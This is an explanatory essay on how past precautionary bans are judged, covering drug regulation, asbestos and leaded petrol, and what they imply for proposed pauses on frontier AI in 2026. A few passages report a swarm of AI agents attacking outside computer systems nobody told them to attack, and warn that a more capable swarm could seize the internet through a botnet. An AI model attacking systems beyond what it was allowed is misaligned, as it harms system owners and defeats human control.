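# What past precautionary bans on technology imply for pausing frontier AI

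## Precautionary bans, how they are judged afterwards, and the AI pauses now proposed

A precautionary restriction is a ban, moratorium or limit that governments, scientists or companies place on a technology before anyone has established that it does the harm people fear. In the second half of the twentieth century, governments and scientists restricted nuclear power, the insecticide DDT, genetically modified crops, research that joins DNA from different organisms, and supersonic passenger flight while experts still disagreed about the size of the danger. Campaigners have asked for some kind of restraint on frontier AI training since 2023, and the heads of several AI companies have done so since the summer of 2026. Frontier AI training is the development of models at least as capable as the best that exist. Supporters and opponents of an AI pause both cite the older cases. The lessons of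 those cases depend a good deal on what each restriction actually stopped and how one counts its effects.

### The precautionary principle

The legal idea behind these restrictions is the precautionary principle, which West German environmental policy took up in the 1970s and which later spread into treaties and European Union law. In its weak form, the principle is that uncertainty is no reason to delay action. The standard wording comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of "full scientific certainty" does not excuse putting off cost-effective measures. A government can accept this and still do very little, because the weak form does not specify how large a risk would justify how costly a measure.

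The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to introduce the technology. They must show that it is safe, and the restriction stands until they do. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and wrote that the proponent of an activity should carry this burden. Most countries already regulate medicines this way, and a company may not sell a new drug until its trials satisfy a regulator. The requirement is much harder to meet for a technology with many uses. It is harder to show that something is harmless than to show that it does harm, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and in the meantime doubt alone keeps the restriction in place.

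Both forms appear in the AI debate. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) describes a Senate speech after the November 2026 midterm elections in which Senator Bernie Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His argument supports acting under uncertainty but doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. The campaign group PauseAI goes further in *The Feasibility of a Pause*, which warns supporters to make sure a pause is "not lifted until it's actually safe to keep developing frontier AI".

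### Bans, moratoria, funding pauses and slowdowns

People use the word "ban" for measures of very different strength. Strictly, a ban prohibits an activity with no planned end, though it seldom covers everything. The 1973 US rule against civil supersonic flight applied only over land, so Concorde could still serve New York. A moratorium, or pause, is a restriction meant to be temporary, with or without a stated end date. In 1974 a committee of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until the hazards had been assessed, and most of the field complied until a conference the following February.

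A funding pause withholds money for an activity but leaves it legal. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It could only ask privately funded laboratories to join, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. A slowdown lets work continue at a lower rate, for instance through licensing, compulsory tests or limits on inputs. People in AI now call a deliberate slowdown "pacing". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

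These differences limit what we can conclude about one case from another. A permanent ban on a useful product gives up its benefits for good, while a one-year pause gives up roughly one year of them. A death toll calculated for a permanent ban must therefore at least be adjusted for duration before we apply it to a pause.

### How a retrospective assessment works

A retrospective assessment compares what happened under a restriction with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Economists, epidemiologists and historians use different methods, but the work involves the same four steps.

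1. **Fix the restriction's actual content.** The assessor establishes what the rule prohibited, where, from what date and with which exemptions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's order of 1972 ended nearly all use of DDT on American crops and left its use against disease-carrying insects legal. Anyone who treats that order as a worldwide ban on spraying against malaria has gone wrong before doing any arithmetic. Enforcement belongs here too, because a rule that nobody enforces has few effects to measure.
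2. **Build a counterfactual.** This is the estimated course of events had the restriction not existed. Nobody can observe it. An assessor may extend the earlier trend, compare the country with a similar one that imposed no restriction, or construct a model. All of these can mislead: the trend might have turned anyway, the other country may differ in some way that matters, and a model's results follow from its assumptions.
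3. **Count direct and substitute harms.** Direct harms are those that the technology would have done and that the restriction prevented. Substitute harms come from whatever people used in its place, such as the coal plant that runs because a reactor does not. The assessor has to set one against the other.
4. **Count forgone benefits.** These are the products nobody sold and the research nobody did. They are usually the hardest item to estimate, since they leave no records.

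For a temporary restriction, the fourth item is mostly a matter of delay and can be roughly measured as the yearly benefit multiplied by the number of years lost. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. A restriction that delayed such a cure by three years would deny it to the patients who needed it in those years, but later patients would still get it.

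### An invented example

Suppose a government bans a food preservative for ten years because it may cause cancer. Later studies confirm that it does, and that at the old level of use it would have killed 200 people a year. But food spoils faster without the preservative, and during the ban food poisoning kills 500 people a year. Two researchers accept these figures and, for simplicity, ignore the price of food and any other benefit of the preservative.

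They disagree about one number, how many people would have died of food poisoning each year if the preservative had stayed on sale. The first researcher assumes that deaths would have stayed at 200 a year, the figure for the last year before the ban. The second noticed that bacteria were becoming resistant to the preservative, and estimates that deaths would have risen to an average of 400 a year even without the ban.

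| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning deaths a year without the ban (estimate) | 200 | 400 |
| Poisoning deaths a year under the ban (observed) | 500 | 500 |
| Extra poisoning deaths over ten years | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Cancer deaths prevented over ten years | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Net result of the ban | 1,000 more deaths | 1,000 fewer deaths |

If *c* is the number of poisoning deaths there would have been each year without the ban, the ban caused a net 10 × (500 − *c* − 200) deaths over the decade, or 10 × (300 − *c*). The ban therefore increased total deaths if *c* is below 300 and reduced them if *c* is above 300. Death certificates from the ban years record the 500 deaths but cannot show *c*. To estimate it, the researchers would have to argue about bacterial resistance, which at first seems to have little to do with the ban.

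The same table also shows how a true figure can mislead. A critic of the ban could publish only the 3,000, as "the death toll of the ban", and a defender could publish only the 2,000, as the lives it saved. Both would be reporting a gross figure and leaving out the figure that offsets it.

The result also depends on how long the ban made a difference. Suppose shoppers already distrusted the preservative, and shops would have dropped it after four years without any law. The first researcher's figure for the ban's net loss then falls from 1,000 deaths over ten years to 400, because the losses in the last six years would have happened anyway.

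### Errors in both directions

Regulators who decide before the evidence is complete will sometimes be wrong. A regulatory false positive is a restriction on an activity that later research shows, with high confidence, does not pose the suspected risk. Canada banned the sweetener saccharin as a food additive in 1977 because it gave rats bladder tumours, but later research traced the tumours to a mechanism that does not operate in humans. A regulatory false negative is a real hazard that authorities leave unrestricted despite early warnings. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common form until 1999.

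The words "with high confidence" matter in the first definition because a restriction can look needless in hindsight even though the risk was real. If an activity carries a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, then nineteen times out of twenty no disaster would have happened even without a restriction. Calling a restriction a false positive therefore requires evidence about the hazard itself, as with saccharin, and not just the absence of a disaster. Restriction also makes such evidence scarcer, since a product that nobody uses generates no data on its users. Many arguments for pausing AI concern a danger of this kind, large and without precedent, so the historical record alone cannot supply the most important entry in the four-step count.

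A further complication is the risk-risk trade-off, in which reducing one risk raises another. The preservative ban is an example, with fewer cancers and more poisonings. Leakage can also produce one, if a restricted activity moves to places, people or methods that the restriction does not cover and is done less carefully there. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses such trade-offs to object to the strong form of the precautionary principle. If every course of action, including restriction, carries some unproven risk, a rule that forbids unproven risks forbids every course. Defenders of precaution can reply that the rule is meant for the gravest dangers and that the others call for ordinary weighing, but they must then explain which dangers qualify.

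Amodei's case against a full AI pause rests partly on such a trade-off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. On this view, a domestic pause would reduce the risk from hasty development but increase the risk from those who continue.

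### Who has proposed which kind of AI pause

The best-known early proposal is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The laboratories went on training. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

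Some companies have promised to pause under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced the company's safeguards, and later pledges from OpenAI and Meta to halt development in similar circumstances. Sanders says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments.

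On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatures later reached 1,386. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Their request would not restrict anything and has no duration. Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down if needed. They explained that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

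Amodei's essay of September 2026 went further and called for an immediate slowdown, for two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He set no length for the slowdown, but thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, while a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused US organisations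 of fearmongering.

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 added an outline for legislation. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety. There would also be a waiting period after training, during which a company could not use a markedly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the suggested length as 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic would try a 14-day version that could lengthen over time, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no security incident lay behind the delay, according to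 Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. By the definitions above, the delay is a small moratorium inside one company.

Others want development to stop. PauseAI wants an international treaty banning further frontier development until it is safe to continue, and argues that a ban in the United States alone would be enough to begin with. Most of the precedents it lists are treaties, including the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Biological Weapons Convention. *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), by its German branch, PauseAI Deutschland, describes a rally of about 90 people that the branch held in Berlin on 1 November 2026 to ask Germany to start negotiations with EU states and partners such as Britain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI,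 published a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training and prohibit research that advances dangerous capabilities until development could continue without catastrophic risk.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, take a position close to these. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. They think that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that a domestic slowdown is probably not enough because the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

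Sanders has proposed two measures. On 25 March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium that would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation, as Gizmodo reported in *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, along with a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The ban's scope is less clear than its name suggests. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the target as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, uses a wider definition that includes systems that "match or exceed"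 human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might apply that definition to models already in use.

The remaining bills would give the government standing powers over AI companies but would not impose a general pause of a set length. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep an advanced model off the market until it was approved, which would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

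The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November, comes closest to pacing. It would let a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to frontier development. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also describes an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that this authority would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures only after 18 months.

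## The view that past bans cost more than they prevented

Opponents of an AI pause often cite past restrictions that they believe did more harm than the restricted technologies would have done. This argument developed in American political science, law and economics from the 1970s onwards, and much of its evidence comes from drug regulation. Its proponents accept that some technologies are dangerous, but they think governments predictably overestimate the danger, and that withholding a good product can cause deaths just as allowing a bad one can.

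### Deaths that nobody investigates

When a regulator lets a dangerous product onto the market, people can identify the victims. Doctors can diagnose the injury, newspapers can photograph it, and a legislature can ask which official signed the approval. The standard case is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies around 1960. People also die when a regulator holds back a drug that would have worked, but they die of the disease they already had. Their death certificates don't mention the drug, and their families don't know that a regulator withheld it.

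Officials have reason to worry more about approving a bad product than about rejecting a good one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the mid-1970s, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug. Suppose an agency approves products whose test results score above a cut-off. Because tests are imperfect, a higher cut-off keeps out more good products as well as more bad ones. An agency that is blamed only for the bad products it approves will tend to raise the cut-off past the point where extra caution saves lives. It will also be slow to notice the mistake, because nobody collects data on patients who never took a rejected drug.

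The pressure on officials can change, though. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental drugs, and the agency later created faster routes to approval. Unlike those activists, someone whose illness an AI system might help cure in 2035 has no particular drug to ask for, so on this view the bias should be stronger for AI than it was for medicines.

### Trial and error against anticipation

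In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky turned this complaint into a theory of how societies become safer. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, with resilience, which means accepting small failures, learning from them and recovering in better shape. He described anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*). He thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because nobody can tell in advance which of many imagined dangers will turn out to be real.

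Anticipation can also cause harm. According to a summary of his work by Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead to a replacement that people know much less about. Rules that require today's safest practice also prevent anyone from finding a safer one. Safety spending also makes people poorer, which matters because wealthier people eat better and see doctors more often. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, concludes from this that a regulation must at least save more people than it kills.

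Shortly before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, Wildavsky argued in an article that "no risk is the highest risk of all". In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted him, since accidents show that risk is part of life. That reply is too easy, because it would fit any accident. The aftermath was better evidence for his side. The accident caused no immediate deaths, and the American nuclear industry used it to overhaul the training of reactor operators.

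Wildavsky's theory has an exception that matters for AI. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined surroundings so precarious that "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe", where people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Someone who believes that a serious AI failure would be of this kind can therefore accept everything Wildavsky says about chemicals and still favour an AI pause.

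### Risk on every side

Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including restriction. His example in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) is arsenic in American drinking water. Regulators wanted to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. In the worst case, the old limit was killing over 100 people a year, but the new one might save as few as six.

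A regulation's cost may also kill people by making them poorer. Sunstein cites estimates that society loses one life for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million a regulation costs. On those estimates, a $200 million rule would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. If it saved only six people, it would do net harm on the first two estimates, but if it saved 100, it would do net good on all three. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these figures and says researchers dispute whether the effect exists. But the strong precautionary principle requires only a plausible risk, and the new limit poses one just as the old limit does, so the principle rules out both.

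Sunstein argues that many people find the precautionary principle helpful because they see only some of the effects of following it. People feel a loss more keenly than a gain they never had, tend to assume that nature is benign, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind, so air crashes frighten them more than heat waves do. When they consider one hazard and overlook the rest, "better safe than sorry" seems to give clear advice.

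Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the principle fails because it leads "in no direction at all", an objection that also applies to a rule in favour of new technology. He asks for a comparison of the risks on each side, which is not strictly an argument that past bans cost more than they prevented. He also thinks unlikely catastrophes deserve careful attention, and that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. His critique therefore counts against pausing AI merely because its safety is unproven, but not against pausing it because the estimated risks of continuing are larger than those of pausing.

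### The drug lag

The best-known attempt at such a comparison concerns medicines. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Until then, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the FDA did not object within a set time. The amendments also required companies to prove that the drug worked and to wait for explicit approval. Thalidomide had never gone on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer had held it up under the older safety rule.

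In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of what the 1962 amendments had cost. He worked out how the number of new drugs had followed the size of the market before 1962 and projected that relationship forward. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. His projection showed no such fall, so he attributed the gap to the amendments. He then valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay above the price.

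Peltzman also looked for the benefit, money saved on useless drugs. He reasoned that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they see that it doesn't work, so if the amendments had kept out many such drugs, sales of new drugs should have held up better over time after 1962 than before. He found little difference. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a friendly profile in a libertarian magazine, gives his result as a net cost of $300–400 million a year, at a time when Americans spent about $5 billion a year on drugs. The profile describes this sum as sickness and death that the withheld drugs could have prevented, but Peltzman calculated it from prices and sales, not by counting deaths.

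Milton Friedman publicized the findings in a *Newsweek* column, and others compared countries. William Wardell, the clinical pharmacologist who coined the term "drug lag", found that many drugs reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But Wardell was right about the wider family of drugs, the beta-blockers. When the FDA approved another beta-blocker for heart-attack survivors in 1981, officials expected it to save thousands of lives a year, and critics pointed out that each year of delay must have led to as many deaths.

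*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) commented on Peltzman's study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, which had published it. The main later challenge to the study is that new drugs might have become scarcer even without the amendments, because chemists had already found the easy ones and thalidomide had made companies and doctors more careful. Britain offers a comparison because it had the same science and the same scare but looser rules for most of the 1960s. Over that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. By that comparison, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and other factors caused the rest of the decline.

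Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is open to doubt as well. The amendments also made the FDA review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors may have already stopped prescribing most of those, in which case patients gained little from their removal, but nearly a third of all the products reviewed is a lot for doctors to have identified by trial and error.

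Later work in this tradition adds more evidence. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) compares the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with "off-label" uses, which the FDA hasn't assessed but doctors prescribe anyway. It concludes that the agency does net harm. The off-label comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because those drugs have already passed safety tests for some other use. *Peltzman Revisited* finds large net benefits in two recent cases in which the FDA moved faster, generic drugs after 2017 and the Covid vaccines of 2020. The vaccine makers still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so that case supports quicker checking more than no checking. Many supporters of AI pacing also want quicker checking.

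### The argument applied to AI

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made much the same argument against the 2023 open letter. He and two co-authors argued that consumer protection law, civil rights law and the power to recall defective products already cover AI, and that governments should develop new tools as actual problems appear. He also credited America's lead in digital technology to its refusal to restrict the industry in advance.

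This approach works if problems appear while they are still small. The attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems in 2026 hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so a follower of Wildavsky could call it a small error to learn from. Amodei takes it as a warning about how fast the errors may grow. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

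Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He did not estimate how many people would die. An estimate would require knowing which cures depend on more capable models, how long a restriction would delay them, and how many people the models themselves might kill, a risk his claim does not address.

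Amodei accepts part of this view, although he is the best-known advocate of pacing. He calls a pause undesirable partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits. Unlike Andreessen, he thinks a delay of an extra year or two is worthwhile if it greatly reduces the chance of disaster.

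Critics of his 2026 proposals have mostly attacked the means. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down by themselves if they wished. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks objected to two requests he saw as attached to their warnings. One was an exemption from antitrust law, "so you can form a cartel", and the other was an approval process that would replace product liability, under which people sue a company whose product has harmed them. Liability is a legal form of trial and error and has the same limit, since it deters a company only from harms that it could pay for and that leave someone able to sue.

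After Amodei's November essay, Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to his company's advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that compliance is a fixed cost that large laboratories can absorb and small developers cannot. He also objected to a proposal to apply safety rules to models above a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his claim that this threshold is about 100 times below the leading models and would therefore cover many smaller developers.

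The history of drug regulation gives the capture argument some support. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that pharmaceutical innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation raised its costs and risks. But a rule can favour large companies and still prevent more harm than it causes. The capture argument is a good reason to set a threshold high enough to exempt small developers, but a weaker reason not to restrict the few companies at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about small models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

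*National Review*, a conservative magazine, published two critical pieces on 1 December. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) says that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That seems overstated, because on the day of his essay OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on superintelligence and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep AI under human control. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) criticizes activists who want to stop AI development altogether and who model their effort on the campaign of the late 1970s and 1980s to halt the nuclear arms race. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called that campaign "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Neither piece depends on a count of losses from past bans, and neither does *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, in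 which Leavy (2026) objects to leakage.

### What the position needs to be true

The claim that past bans did more harm than good, and that an AI pause would do the same, depends on several matters of fact:

- Without the restriction, people would have used the technology widely and it would have worked. The large death tolls that critics attribute to the retreat from nuclear power, and to limits on DDT and genetically modified rice, all assume this.
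- The restriction caused the loss. If a technology was already in decline because of cost, resistance or public distrust, as new drugs may partly have been in the 1960s, only some of the loss belongs to the rule.
- What people used instead was worse, or they went without.
- Regulators err towards restriction more often, or at greater cost, than they err towards permission. The incentives that Schmidt described make this plausible for drug approval, but industries also lobby against restrictions, and few technologies need a regulator's permission before they go on sale.
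- Society could have recovered from the mistakes that the restriction prevented, and learned from them in time.
- For AI in particular, the lost benefits must come from the frontier. If researchers could find most of the cures with models that already exist, a pause on training more capable ones would delay far fewer of them than Andreessen's claim implies.

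## The view that societies have more often acted too late

Many public health researchers think that governments usually restrict a dangerous product decades after the first good evidence against it, and that such delays have killed far more people than needless bans have. The fullest statement of this view is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies policymakers with environmental information. In it, experts described the histories of 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and overfishing. They covered when the early warnings came, what governments and companies did about them, and what followed. A second volume, published in 2013, brought the total to 34 hazards.

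In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee, who started the series, counts only five precautionary actions among its 34 case histories. They include Europe's ban on hormones in cattle feed and France's 1984 ban on tributyl tin, a toxic ingredient of paint for ships' hulls. Most of the other histories describe regulatory false negatives, in which regulators treated something harmful as safe. According to the agency, people who were wrongly certain that a product was harmless helped delay action in most of the cases published in 2001.

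One reason the agency gives for the delays is that preventing a hazard costs identifiable companies money straight away, while doing nothing harms people years later who may never learn what made them ill. Critics of drug regulation describe a similar imbalance but conclude that officials restrict too much. Both could be right, because the rules differ. A new medicine stays off the market until a regulator approves it, so official inaction keeps it from patients, whereas inaction on asbestos and leaded petrol left people exposed because both were already on sale. Most technologies reach the market without anyone's permission, so officials are more likely to err by acting too late on them.

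### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, warned that asbestos workers had damaged lungs and that the dust, under a microscope, consisted of jagged particles like glass. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe what happened next. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said that all ten people in his workroom had died except him. Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories now took more care over dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked the patient's story. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

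An official British study of 363 asbestos workers in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them and in two-thirds of those who had done the work for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust regulations the next year but brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 people with mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, 45 of whom had been exposed to asbestos. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but Britain's full ban did not take effect until 1999.

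Part of the delay came from what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear, and mesothelioma about 40. Suppose a doctor in 1955 finds many lung cancers among people who started work in 1930. The factory owner can reply that the air is much cleaner now. Nobody can refute him until the recruits of 1955 begin to fall ill, around 1980, and by then the air is cleaner again and he can give the same reply. Murray had used this argument in 1906. An authority that waits for evidence about present conditions will be a generation late as long as conditions keep changing.

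Gee and Greenberg estimate that asbestos will eventually cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over the following decades. That total includes people whom no realistic rule would have saved. A Dutch estimate comes closer to measuring the harm caused by delay. It suggests that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. The study was done for Greenpeace Netherlands, which campaigns against such hazards, but a large reduction is plausible because European asbestos imports did not peak until the mid-1970s.

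Asbestos also saved lives by preventing fires and improving brakes. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued that it "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". But some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s, and by the 1970s most uses of asbestos had substitutes. The case for a ban is therefore strong for 1965 but much weaker for 1898, the date from which people often measure the delay. Deane's evidence justified controlling the dust and recording who died, but Britain did neither properly.

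### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, chemists at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, which happens when petrol ignites too soon. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee date the first warning to 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. In 1924 the additive killed about a dozen workers in the plants that made it, some of them after violent hallucinations, and New York State banned leaded petrol. At a conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed the harm.

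The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, then suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. This moratorium failed because of how the committee used the time. Within seven months it had examined only 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, but warned that longer exposure might be harmful and urged the government to fund further studies. The government did not, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive. Kovarik (2005) writes in *ETHYL* that 90 percent of American petrol was leaded from 1930 to 1976.

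The evidence that changed opinion came from outside the industry. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in December 1973, 51 years after Clark's warning, and an appeal court upheld the order in 1976. In 1979 Needleman showed that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. As the use of lead in petrol halved between 1976 and 1980, the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent.

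The harm from leaded petrol was mostly lost intelligence, heart disease and kidney disease, so a death toll would miss much of it. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. Precaution was only one reason the exposure ended. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and from 1970 wanted unleaded fuel, because lead ruins catalytic converters. An earlier ban would probably have reduced engine performance very little. American government tests in 1933 found that petrol with 20 percent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, although alcohol was expensive.

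### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A collection of disasters cannot show whether governments also restrict many harmless things. While preparing the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. The cases came from searches for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", from following up references, and from interviews with people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

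Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, counted a case as a regulatory false positive if a public authority had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They define high confidence as 67 to 95 percent, on a scale developed for climate science. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and on individual journal articles only where there was no review. If expert bodies disagreed, they usually did not count the case.

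Their published list sorts the cases as follows.

| Category | Cases | Share | Reason for the classification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | 36% | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | The hazard exists and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | 13% | No authority restricted anything | MMR vaccine and autism |
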